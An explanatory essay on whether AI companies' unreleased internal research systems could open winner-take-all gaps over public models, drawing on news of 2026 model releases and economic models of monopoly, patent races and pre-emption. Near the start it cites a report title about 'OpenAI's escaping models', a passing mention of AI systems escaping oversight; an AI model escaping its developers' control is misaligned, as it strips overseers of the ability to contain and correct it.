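# Do private AI research systems create winner-take-all gaps over public models?

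## What is a private AI research system, and what would it mean for one to take all?

A private research system is an AI model, together with its tools and computing power, that its developer uses for research but does not offer to the public. Several AI companies now run one. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who know the internal debates at the two American developers. They told her that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have put on the market. She does not name her sources or give a figure for the difference.

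If only one company has the best research tool in a field, it might make most of the discoveries and most of the money that follows. But outsiders might catch up within months, or there might be so many of them that they can keep up with weaker tools.

### What a research agent does

A research agent is a copy of a model that works through a research task in many steps. It reads the problem, picks an approach, writes and runs code or drafts an argument, looks at the result, and tries again. The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, so a company can run as many copies at once as its computers can hold.

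Mathematics offers the clearest examples. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results that, by its own account, each resolve or substantially advance a long-standing open problem. They came from an internal version of Astra, then its unreleased next model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the text the model processed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of Sol, a model it already sold. That figure excludes the cost of training the model and of the human work. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised the arguments, rewriting them so that a computer can check each step.

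Most agent work inside the companies is more ordinary than this, and much of it is software work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports two company disclosures. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI said that within six months it had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold, which means the share must have started at 1% or less. Both figures measure how much the companies use their agents, not how much faster the research goes.

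### Four forms of access

A model's developer decides who may send it requests and who may copy its weights. The same model can therefore exist in four forms: internal only, restricted access, public service and open weights. For some years after ChatGPT appeared, launching a model usually meant opening it to anyone. The Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) reports that this year companies began giving their most capable models first to users they trust and only later, perhaps, to everyone else.

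Anthropic described Model 2, which it uses only internally, in a risk report on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and Anthropic has no current plan to release it. Anthropic wrote of a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one to its Mythos models earlier in the year. It also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to release, so a company with an unreleased model is not necessarily hoarding it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's report, points out that Model 2 may simply be specialised for in-house work.

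Under restricted access, only selected organisations may use the model. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). Google first gave access to cybersecurity workers it had picked, and planned to add paying customers once the model had passed more safety tests.

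Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, is public in the sense that anyone can pay to use it, but the model file stays on machines that Anthropic controls. A second product, Mythos 5.1, runs on the same model with different safeguards. According to Xataka, Fable has additional safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and the development of AI models. The safeguards on AI development matter to outsiders because a public model can match a private one in underlying ability and still do less of the work that produces the next model.

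An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. In November 2026 the software company Cognition announced SWE-2.1, a coding model it had trained further from an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. This illustrates how open weights let one firm build on another's finished model. The news comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, an aggregator relaying another outlet, so it is weak evidence about SWE-2.1's quality.

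Models move between these forms, sometimes quickly. Astra was internal when it produced the ten results in August, and OpenAI released it in the first days of September, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported. OpenAI had the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready for its developer conference but cancelled the launch the day before. In June, Anthropic suspended access to two models for almost three weeks to comply with American export controls. Only an open-weight release is irreversible, because the developer cannot recall files that others have already copied.

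### Four things that "gap" can mean

A capability gap is the difference between two systems on a common scale of ability at one date. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a scale. The research organisation Epoch AI computes it from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models; there were 41 at the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. The difficulty is that different models sit different tests, and that the older tests become too easy to tell strong models apart. Epoch's answer, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows a logistic curve:

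score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. A steep slope means that a little more capability raises the score a lot. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between ECI values are meaningful, and a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time.

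The index has two weaknesses for comparing private systems with public ones. Epoch sees some evidence that developers tune open-weight models to the benchmarks more aggressively than proprietary models, so the true gap between the two may be larger than the scores suggest. Epoch also needs at least four benchmark results to score a model, so an internal model gets no score unless its developer releases enough results.

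Lag is the time one system needs to reach the level another has already reached. If the leader gains r points a year and the follower trails by L years, the capability gap is r × L points. For example, if an outsider always trails by four months and the leader gains 15 points a year, about the pace of the best models since 2024, the gap is 15 × 4/12 = 5 points. If the pace triples to 45 points a year, the same lag produces a gap of 15 points. By Epoch's rough conversion, the outsider's model would go from managing tasks half as long as the leader's to managing tasks an eighth as long, even though the lag hasn't changed. If the gap instead stayed at 5 points while the pace tripled, the lag would shrink to about 40 days. A claim that "the gap is growing" is therefore of little use unless it specifies whether it means the lag or the capability gap.

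The output gap is the difference in useful results. It depends on capability, the number of agents, and how many results can be checked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm runs 1,000 agents, each with a 3% chance of solving an open problem in a given week, and outsiders run 20,000 weaker agents with a 1% chance each. The firm can expect 30 solutions a week, and the outsiders can expect 200, provided they never work on the same problem twice. But if the outsiders have only enough experts to check 20 results a week, while the firm can check all of its own, the firm leads 30 to 20 even though neither model has changed. Running more of the weaker agents also doesn't help with problems they have no chance of solving.

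The profit gap, the difference in what the parties earn, may not grow or shrink with any of these. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. He had worked with Claude, in what Mills describes as an unreleased research version. He posted the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean checks that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. An early report, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, cited no outsider who had checked the files. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard soon said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof is right, according to The New York Times, as cited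 in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*.

If Alpöge is right, this would be one of the largest discoveries in mathematics, but the prize is only $1 million, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Large parts of number theory rest on a general version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge says his method also proves, and every mathematician working in those areas would benefit for free. This one result would therefore create an enormous gap in research output but almost no gap in profit. Conversely, a firm whose model is no better than its rivals' could still earn most of the money because it has the customers.

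### What would count as taking all

Winner-take-all means that a small advantage brings one party nearly the whole reward. In the milder form, winner-take-most, the leader gets more than half and the others get enough to keep competing. If a company had a tenth more capability than the next firm and made nine-tenths of the world's discoveries, that would be winner-take-all. A company that made nine-tenths of the discoveries by running nine-tenths of the world's research agents would be dominant, but this would not be winner-take-all, because its reward would be in proportion to its resources.

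There are at least three different rewards to take, and each calls for its own observation.

| Reward | Winner-take-most | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | Rivals' lag lengthens, then settles | Rivals' lag grows without limit |
| Discoveries in a field | One firm makes more than half | One firm makes nearly all |
| Profit | One firm earns more than half | One firm earns nearly all |

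An observer could see a lag lengthen at every measurement, say from four months to six to nine, with no sign of levelling off, but could never see it grow without limit. Discoveries are hard to count because companies choose which ones to announce. OpenAI called its ten results a selection, and no one can work out from a list of successes what share of a field's discoveries the firm makes.

"Winner-take-all" also implies a single winner. If several firms have private systems, those systems could pull far ahead of public models without any one firm taking all. Mills's sources describe powerful unreleased models at two companies. In September 2026, as Hindustan Times recounts, Alpöge, acting in a personal capacity, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published work showing that a smooth external force can make some equations of fluid motion fail within a finite time. On the same day,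 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about such equations. This is only one episode, and the parties have quarrelled over it, but it does not seem to show one firm far ahead of the rest.

### Two opposed expectations

One camp expects a private lead to compound. In this view, a private system writes code and generates training data for its successor, which does the same work better, while outsiders receive each generation late or never and so always do their research with an older one. Shortly after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* described internal models as increasingly able to do the research and development behind the next generation, "creating a recursive loop". Their concern was theft and security failures rather than market share, but a compounding lead would depend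 on the same loop. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists uses for Model 2 that fit this account well: writing software, generating training data, and automating engineering tasks.

Anthropic has given some evidence of how fast the loop runs. Its August risk report saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. On 1 September, the company judged that Fable 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on internal progress was in line with current trends. These are a company's assessments of its own products, and they are consistent with a loop that exists but does not yet make anyone fall further behind.

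The other camp expects imitation and the larger number of outside researchers to erase the lead. To earn money from a model, a firm usually has to let people use it, which also lets competitors study it. Some competitors practise distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI shut down a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it attributed partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, whose open weights Cognition later built on. Neither Xataka nor the aggregator connects the two events. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released internal figures on training progress and conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. OpenAI is also offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. No company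 employs that many researchers in that many fields, and each of these researchers knows problems that an AI developer's staff have never heard of.

Much of the disagreement is about access. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, and a hundred thousand scientists don't help the public side if the model they get is a generation old. Yet a firm that keeps its best model private also gives up the sales that would pay for the next one. Some people in Mills's account favour a middle course, in which companies keep the strongest models in-house and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders would then share in the output, but the companies would still control the size of the capability gap.

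## When do economic models predict a single winner?

Economists have studied single-winner outcomes in markets, where firms compete for customers, and in research races, where firms pursue the same discovery and the first to make it gets the prize. An AI company with a private research system is in both, because it sells models and uses them to look for discoveries. In each setting, the prediction depends on a few assumptions, and changing one of them can change the predicted outcome from a monopoly to many competing firms.

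### Superstars

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why a few performers earn vast sums while others who are almost as good earn little. Part of his answer was that listeners don't accept several mediocre concerts in place of one excellent concert. The other part was that a recording costs hardly more to supply to a million people than to a thousand, so the best performer can serve nearly everyone who wants her. Suppose a million people each buy one recording of the same piece, all recordings have the same price, and everyone can hear which is best. The best singer then makes all million sales, even if she is only 1% better than the next.

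If the second singer can cut her price, though, she can win listeners back. The best singer then has to lower her price until it exceeds the second singer's by no more than the extra 1% is worth to a listener. She still makes every sale, but on each one she earns only the value of her small advantage. So one seller can take all the customers without earning much money. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, also disputes Rosen's result, arguing that a few firms can collect most of a market's earnings even where Rosen's conditions fail, and that small differences in quality need not produce large differences in earnings.

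A public AI model is like the recording because the developer can run another copy cheaply and the best model can in principle serve everyone. A private system has no customers, so Rosen's argument applies to its results instead. A proof or a chemical formula can be copied for free, and few people will pay for the second proof of a theorem. Whether outsiders can compete then depends on his assumption about substitution. They can make up for a weaker model by making more attempts only if many weak attempts add up to a strong one, as they may when agents screen thousands of candidate compounds.

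### Natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. This happens when a firm pays a large fixed cost F before it sells anything and then a small cost c for each unit. If it sells q units, its average cost is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion training a model and $1 on each unit of work the model does, and customers want 10 billion units. One firm can supply them at an average cost of $2 per unit. Two firms that split the market must each train a model, so their average cost is $3 per unit.

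In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) apply this reasoning to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that firms train once and then adapt to many tasks. Training is the big fixed cost, adapting the model to each use is a smaller one, and running it is cheap. One model can also serve many industries, so the fixed cost spreads further than it would for a specialised product. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading systems had grown about threefold a year for fifteen years. The faster this cost grows, the fewer developers a market of a given size can support. In the version published in *Economic Policy*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) added natural monopolies to the abstract as a possible future.

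But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra decline to predict whether it will grow faster than training costs. Suppose that all developers together earn $60 billion above their running costs from one generation of models, and that training a competitive model costs $10 billion. The market can support six firms. If the training cost then triples with each generation while earnings only double, the market can support four firms in the next generation, then two, then one. If earnings also triple, it can continue to support six.

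The AI market looked nothing like a monopoly in the evidence that Korinek and Vipra collected in November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead when they circulated their first draft in September 2023. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. OpenAI's top model would be expected to win 55.3% of such comparisons against Google's best model and 57.7% against the fourth-ranked developer's. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

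Economists call this last pattern Bertrand competition. When products are close substitutes, each seller undercuts the others until the price falls to the cost of one more unit. Customers benefit greatly, but no seller earns anything towards its fixed costs. An industry with high fixed costs can't sustain such prices forever, so the evidence of fierce competition is less reassuring than it looks. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few survivors with monopoly profits. Entrants accepted the losses because each hoped to be a survivor.

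AI developers lack one of the forces that tipped platform markets toward a single winner. People join a social network because others are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Customers still tend to stay with a supplier they know. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model in which a developer keeps a business customer when a rival appears only if the customer has learned enough that applies solely to that developer's AI model. This kind of habit may help explain why OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue in late 2024, when its technical lead had nearly gone. At the end of 2023, its models powered 69% of the generative AI market by spending, counting both its own products and Microsoft's.

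Two years later, the shake-out has not reduced the market to one firm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announced new leading models in September 2026. The natural-monopoly argument may still prove right, but it concerns how many firms can afford to train a leading model. It doesn't imply that the firm with the best unreleased model will survive. Investors' patience or a large existing customer base could matter more.

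### Races without memory

The earliest models of research races give every competitor a share of the wins, even though discovery seems closer to winner-take-all than a market does, because the second person to prove a theorem usually gets little credit. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) studied contests in which a firm's past work has no effect on its present chance of success, just as last week's losing lottery tickets have no effect on this week's draw. The chance of success per unit of time, called the hazard rate, stays constant for as long as the firm keeps up its effort.

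Write h for one firm's hazard rate and H for the sum of all the firms' rates. The probability that nobody has succeeded by time t is exp(−Ht), and the probability that our firm succeeds in the next instant dt is h dt. Adding up h × exp(−Ht) over all times gives

probability that the firm wins = h / H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader has a rate of 0.6 a year and ten rivals have 0.1 each. The leader wins 0.6/1.6 = 37.5% of races. If it doubles its rate to 1.2, perhaps by running twice as many agents, it wins 1.2/2.2 = 54.5%, and the average wait for the discovery falls from 7.5 months to about 5.5. To win nine races in ten, the leader would need a rate of 9, fifteen times its original rate. An edge over rivals brings more wins, but the edge is not amplified. Between two firms, for example, one with a 10% higher rate wins about 52% of the time.

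The number of races matters as much as the odds in each one. In a single race, one firm always takes the whole prize. Over a hundred independent races on these odds, the leader can expect to win 37 or 38 and will rarely win more than 47. One famous result would therefore look like winner-take-all even if the winner is a large firm with a large share of the results across the whole field.

The formula assumes that every rival has some chance. If the model the ten rivals use cannot solve a problem, their rates are zero and the leader is certain to win, however slowly it works. Suppose a third of the hundred problems are of this kind and the rest follow the odds above. The leader then wins about 58, a winner-take-most result. The leader's share therefore depends heavily on how many of the valuable problems public models cannot solve.

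Research agents may fit the memoryless assumption more closely than human researchers do. An agent that starts each attempt without notes from earlier ones has the same chance of success every time. The assumption fails once the firm stores what its agents learn and later attempts build on it.

### How a week's head start can decide a race

When past research raises a firm's chance of success, one firm can get ahead, and the prediction can change completely. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that each gain experience for as long as they do research. The more experience a firm has, the higher its hazard rate. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, the firm that starts first faces no competition, however small its head start. This result is called ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small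 quantity.

Their result requires research to be profitable for a firm working alone but loss-making for each of two competing firms. Suppose that the prize is worth $10 billion, research costs each firm $2 billion a year, and a firm working alone needs four years on average. Its expected cost is $8 billion, so it expects to make $2 billion. If two equal firms compete and each firm's hazard rate rises in proportion to its experience, the first discovery takes about 2.8 years on average, compared with two years if the hazard rate were constant. Each firm then spends about $5.7 billion on average for an even chance of winning $10 billion, so it expects to lose $0.7 billion.

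A firm deciding whether to continue considers only its future prospects, because it can't recover money already spent, and those prospects improve as it gains experience. In this illustration, a firm facing an equal rival would expect to break even by continuing once it had been running for a little over four months. A firm that started a week earlier reaches this point a week earlier, and from then on it will not quit, whatever its rival does. The follower would still lose money by continuing at that moment, so it must drop out. Both firms can work this out in advance. Working backwards, if the follower will have to quit at about the fourth month, it has no reason to continue in the third, and by the same reasoning it has no reason to start.

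The follower leaves because it can never become the favourite, even though it would have had a better than 49% chance of winning. Fudenberg and colleagues also require threats to be credible. If a firm could bind itself to continue no matter what, even the follower could scare off the leader.

If the race were memoryless and the numbers were the same, no firm would leave. Two firms would cut the average wait exactly in half, from four years to two. Each would spend $4 billion for an even chance of $10 billion, for an expected profit of $1 billion. A third or a tenth firm would also expect a profit, though a smaller one. The single winner therefore results from both accumulating experience and a prize too small to support two firms.

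Little private AI research is likely to meet both conditions. Running a model on an open problem can be inexpensive, as it was for OpenAI's ten results, so a rival that already has a capable model has no reason to abandon a problem because someone else may be ahead. Training a leading model costs enough to deter a follower, but xAI's rise to third place within 17 months shows that a late starter with enough money can make up lost time. In the ε-preemption model, a late starter cannot do this because both firms gain experience at the same fixed speed.

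### Leapfrogging and discouragement

Fudenberg and colleagues then let the follower overtake the leader. In one version, a firm must first make a preliminary invention and then turn it into something it can patent. A firm that is behind in the first stage may get lucky and finish it first. Its chance of winning then jumps, and the former leader may drop out. Depending on the costs and probabilities, the follower may quit at once, keep going until a set time, or quit only if the leader finishes the first stage early.

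Suppose that each firm in the second stage has a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year, with the prize still worth $10 billion, costs of $2 billion a year and a discount rate of 5%. A firm alone in the second stage expects (0.5 × 10 − 2)/(0.05 + 0.5), or about $5.5 billion. If both firms are in it, each expects (0.5 × 10 − 2)/(0.05 + 2 × 0.5), or about $2.9 billion. A firm that loses the first stage can therefore still win the prize, but reaching the second stage is now worth about half as much to it, and it must first pay to finish the first stage. Whether it continues depends on how much experience it has built up in that stage.

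The outcome lies between competition and monopoly. Firms compete hard while they are close, and once one gets far enough ahead, the others leave. This also looks more like the AI industry that Korinek and Vipra described in 2024. In their account, Anthropic and Google each led the leaderboard for a time, and OpenAI repeatedly responded with an updated model soon after losing the lead.

In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers model a long race in which firms choose how hard to work at each step. The leader works harder than the follower, which magnifies its lead, and both work harder when the gap between them is small. Suppose the first of two firms to complete three steps wins, and each has an even chance of completing each step first. The firm that takes the first step then has a 69% chance of winning. If its lead encourages it and discourages its rival, so that it has a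 60% chance at every later step, its chance of winning rises to 82%. It could still lose, and in this example winning would not make it more likely to win the next race.

A lead discourages a follower only if the follower can see that it is behind. The argument also assumes that the follower has nothing else to work on. A university group that learns of a company's progress on one conjecture can switch to one of many other open conjectures. The company then gets one more win, but the group puts its effort into a problem that the company may not be working on.

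### Does the firm on top try harder?

A firm that dominates a market has reasons both to pursue the next invention and to delay it. Gilbert and Newbery studied the reason to pursue it in 1982. Suppose a monopolist will earn $12 billion a year if it gets a new technology. If an entrant gets it instead, the entrant will earn $6 billion and the monopolist $4 billion, because competition lowers prices. Getting the technology is therefore worth $8 billion a year to the monopolist ($12 billion minus $4 billion), but only $6 billion to the entrant. If the technology goes to whoever will spend the most on it, the monopolist wins and keeps its monopoly. It may even patent an invention it does not mean to use.

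In their model, the firm that spends more always gets the invention first. In 1983 Reinganum showed that uncertainty can reverse the prediction. Suppose the incumbent earns $10 billion a year from its current product, and the new technology would earn its owner $20 billion a year and leave everyone else with nothing. The incumbent keeps its old profit until someone makes the discovery, so success would raise its income by only $10 billion a year, compared with $20 billion for the entrant. The incumbent still loses everything if the entrant gets there first, but in Reinganum's model the entrant has the stronger incentive and invests more, so monopolies tend to change hands.

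The two models differ in their assumptions about whether spending guarantees success and how completely the new technology replaces the old. The dominant firm should win again when the innovation is a modest improvement to an existing product and spending reliably brings results, but a challenger has the stronger incentive to invest in a radical innovation that may not work.

An AI company is an incumbent in the market for AI models, where it has an old product to protect, but an entrant in fields such as drugs or materials, where a discovery would replace other firms' profits rather than its own. Reinganum's argument therefore implies that AI companies have a strong reason to use their private systems for research in other industries, and that the established firms there have a weaker reason to race. Those firms may, however, own laboratories and sales networks that the AI company needs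 to earn much from a discovery.

### One race after another

Technical progress in AI is a series of contests, and the winner of one has to compete again in the next. In the step-by-step models of Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) and Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), two firms compete in each industry, and a laggard must catch up with the leader before it can overtake. Firms that are level innovate hard because getting a step ahead lets them escape price competition. A laggard has less to gain, since catching up only brings it back to that competition.

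In the 2005 model, no firm can get more than one step ahead, because when the leader takes a new step, the laggard automatically learns the previous one. Economists call such unpaid benefits to others spillovers. This assumption rules out a runaway leader, so the model isn't evidence that one won't emerge. It does show how spillovers affect the share of time that one firm leads. If two firms stay level for a year on average before one moves ahead, and the laggard needs four months to catch up, one firm leads for a quarter of the time. If secrecy lengthens the catch-up to four years, that share rises to four-fifths. The leader still isn't always the same firm, because each has an even chance of taking the next step whenever they are level.

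In the 2001 version of these models, a little imitation usually speeds up growth because it brings firms level more often, but too much slows growth because nobody gains from being first. In a study of patent policy, Billette de Villemeur and co-authors find that if copying costs enough, firms rush to pre-empt one another, and one may take everything. They recommend making copying that expensive only where demand grows slowly and steadily, which doesn't describe AI well.

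In a quality-ladder model, any firm can overtake the leader directly, without catching up first. Each success brings a monopoly that lasts until another firm succeeds. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds AI to such a model. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but brings the largest rewards. Because AI also helps rivals, discoveries arrive faster and each monopoly ends sooner. For example, if the average monopoly lasts two years and AI doubles the pace of discovery, the average falls to one year. When AI does enough of the research, firms in the model may turn to safer, smaller improvements, because a bold success no longer earns monopoly profits for long enough.

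In this model, AI makes a lasting winner less likely, but only because every research firm has it. If one firm had a much better private system, it would make discoveries faster while the threat from rivals stayed the same. It would then replace its own earlier discoveries more often than rivals displaced it. Bazzichi and colleagues do not study that case, which matters most for private systems.

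In both kinds of model, the firms' research tools are also separate from the prize. In AI, however, the prize for winning one race may be a better tool for the next. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and list it as one reason the leading developer could separate itself from the rest. With such a loop, a series of races can start to behave like one long race in which experience accumulates.

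### When rivals cannot see the progress

The strongest pre-emption results assume that the follower knows exactly how far behind it is. Fudenberg and colleagues dropped this assumption in their last example, where firms choose how hard to work and observe each other's progress only after a delay. A follower can then work harder and overtake the leader before the leader notices, so it stays in the race. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the outcome returns to ε-preemption. Secrecy therefore protects competition in this model, because rivals aren't discouraged by a lead they can't see, and the leader can't respond to a challenge it hasn't noticed.

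Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study races in which each firm's progress is secret and changes at random. A firm with an invention can disclose it now or wait and improve it, at the risk that someone else discloses first. Secrecy can also lead firms to duplicate each other's work, which Hopenhayn and Squintani find likely in the early stages. They were surprised to find that stronger patent rights do not necessarily make firms disclose more.

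Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, built their model with AI companies in mind. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back for safety without a government telling them to. Each firm chooses a speed of development between zero and one, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, below one. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities. Firm 1's profit therefore rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, and the model has no prize that goes only to whichever firm is first.

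The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together along the safety threshold. If the danger is low, permanent pacing won't last because a firm gains more by racing. If the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by departing from it), but unconditional racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

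Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag L. A company's internal model becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only when the company deploys it. A company that breaks the pace can now race unobserved for L and build a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival responds. At intermediate danger, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a limit L*. Pacing fails at low danger and survives at high danger, regardless of the lag.

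One of the paper's illustrations uses α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and g = ½. With these values, the limit L* is about 0.27 of the model's time unit if the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant 0.75. The limit rises to about 0.61 if the rate is 0.9, because a higher risk of disaster makes cheating less attractive. The time unit is arbitrary, so these figures can't be converted into months.

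With the same values, a firm that cheats by racing in secret for one full time unit would gain a lead of half a unit and earn about 4.5 times its rival's profit, which is winner-take-most by the definition used here. The lead would stop growing once the rival found out, because both firms would then race at the same top speed. If both firms expect secrecy and race from the beginning, they stay level, and this joint racing is an equilibrium for every lag in the model. Hidden progress would therefore likely make rivals work harder without making one of them the winner.

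The two firms in this model differ only in their choices. Real developers also differ in computing power, and a developer can profit from an internal model before releasing it by using it to make discoveries or speed up its own work. Fudenberg and Koh also fix the lag in advance, whereas a company can decide how long to hold a model back. They suggest that an outside evaluator who can see internal research would shorten the effective lag and make restraint easier to sustain. In the 1983 patent race, however, a clearer view of a rival's progress makes monopoly more likely. The two results are compatible because a follower that sees the leader's progress may race in the 2026 model, where development has no direct cost, but quit in the 1983 model if it cannot recover its costs.

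Hidden progress could also discourage rivals if they overestimate it. A company can encourage overestimates by announcing its successes and keeping quiet about its failures. None of these models includes that option. There also isn't enough evidence to tell whether outsiders have abandoned problems because of what they believe about unreleased systems.

### Which contests look like these models?

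Private AI research covers several quite different contests, and no single model fits them all.

| Contest | Is the prize indivisible? | Can rivals see progress? | One race or many? | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open problem in mathematics | The credit mostly is; the benefit is not | Rarely, before an announcement | Many | Memoryless race |
| A patentable drug or material | Largely, unless rivals find a substitute | In part, through patents and trials | Many | Race in stages |
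| The next leading AI model | No, several firms can sell one | Mostly after release | One after another | Step-by-step innovation |
| The first AI that improves itself without human help | Possibly | Only if the developer reveals it | Perhaps only one | Pre-emption |

The same-day announcements on the equations of fluid motion fit a race in which rivals cannot see each other's progress rather well, since neither party had dropped out because the other was ahead. A company with much higher hazard rates, meaning a greater chance of solving each problem at any given time, could still make most of the discoveries in mathematics, especially if many problems are beyond public models, but it would have to win the race for each problem separately.

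Drug and materials research is closer to the textbook patent race, because a patent legally excludes others. But the later stages of development take place in laboratories and clinics, where a better AI model gives less of an advantage than it does at the start, so a firm that takes longer to find a candidate can still test one faster.

The market for leading AI models has the most history, and that history supports the step-by-step account, in which leads open and close. But it comes mainly from a period when developers released their best systems soon after finishing them. If they now hold those systems back for longer, laggards may take longer to catch up, and the economic model's outcome depends on that catch-up time.

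Only the last contest has the features that produce a single lasting winner from a small lead. Korinek and Vipra describe it as a limiting case in which a developer whose model can improve itself without human input pulls ever further ahead of its competitors and ends up with a large monopoly. They add the condition that further progress must not become difficult too quickly. Even here, a small lead is decisive only if followers cannot soon reach the same point and then improve just as fast.

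## Why would a firm keep its best research system to itself?

How soon followers catch up depends partly on whether the leader lets them use its best model. A developer with a new research system can use it to make discoveries and build better models, sell access to people who will do the same, or do both. Economists studied the choice between using an invention and selling it long before AI companies faced it.

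### Why a discovery is hard to sell

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose an AI company's agents find a cheaper way to make batteries, and the company offers the recipe to a manufacturer for $50 million. If the company shows the recipe first, the manufacturer can decline and use it anyway. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to spend $50 million on something it has never seen. A manufacturer that does pay can also pass the recipe on at almost no cost.

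Patents remove much of the need for secrecy, because the owner can publish an invention and still sue anyone who uses it without permission. But nobody can patent a theorem, and a patent on a better way of training AI models is hard to enforce when rivals train theirs in private. Where patents don't work, the surest way to earn money from a discovery is often to keep it secret and use it.

Access to a model is much easier to sell than a discovery. Customers can try it on a few of their own problems, see whether it helps, and pay for each use without receiving the weights. The customers make the discoveries, so the developer doesn't have to sell any. Some information still leaks, because rivals can train their own models on the answers (distillation).

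### Who owns what the discovery needs

The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that firms often earn less from their inventions than their imitators do, largely because the inventors lack complementary assets. These are the other things needed to make money from an innovation, such as factories, sales staff or a repair service. One of his examples was EMI, a British music and electronics company that introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals also needed training and servicing, which American companies that already supplied hospitals were better placed to provide. EMI left the business within eight years.

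Teece's advice to inventors depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who owns the assets needed to bring it to market. An inventor with a strong patent can license it and let others make and sell the product. If copying is easy, the inventor should try to own the scarce assets, or find a partner if someone else already controls them.

How this advice applies to a private research system depends on the field. Drug companies own the laboratories and know how to run clinical trials, so an AI company without either would probably do better to sell them access or share the profits. In software, the AI company already has engineers and customers and can build the product itself. In AI research, it owns nearly everything it needs, and the customers who would pay most for the system are its competitors. The company therefore has the strongest reason to keep the system to itself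 for the work that does most to preserve its technical lead.

### Computing power has two uses

Every running copy of a model needs chips, and chips that are serving customers can't run research agents at the same time. A firm that serves customers therefore gives up the research those chips could have done. It does best when an extra hour of computing is worth the same in both uses.

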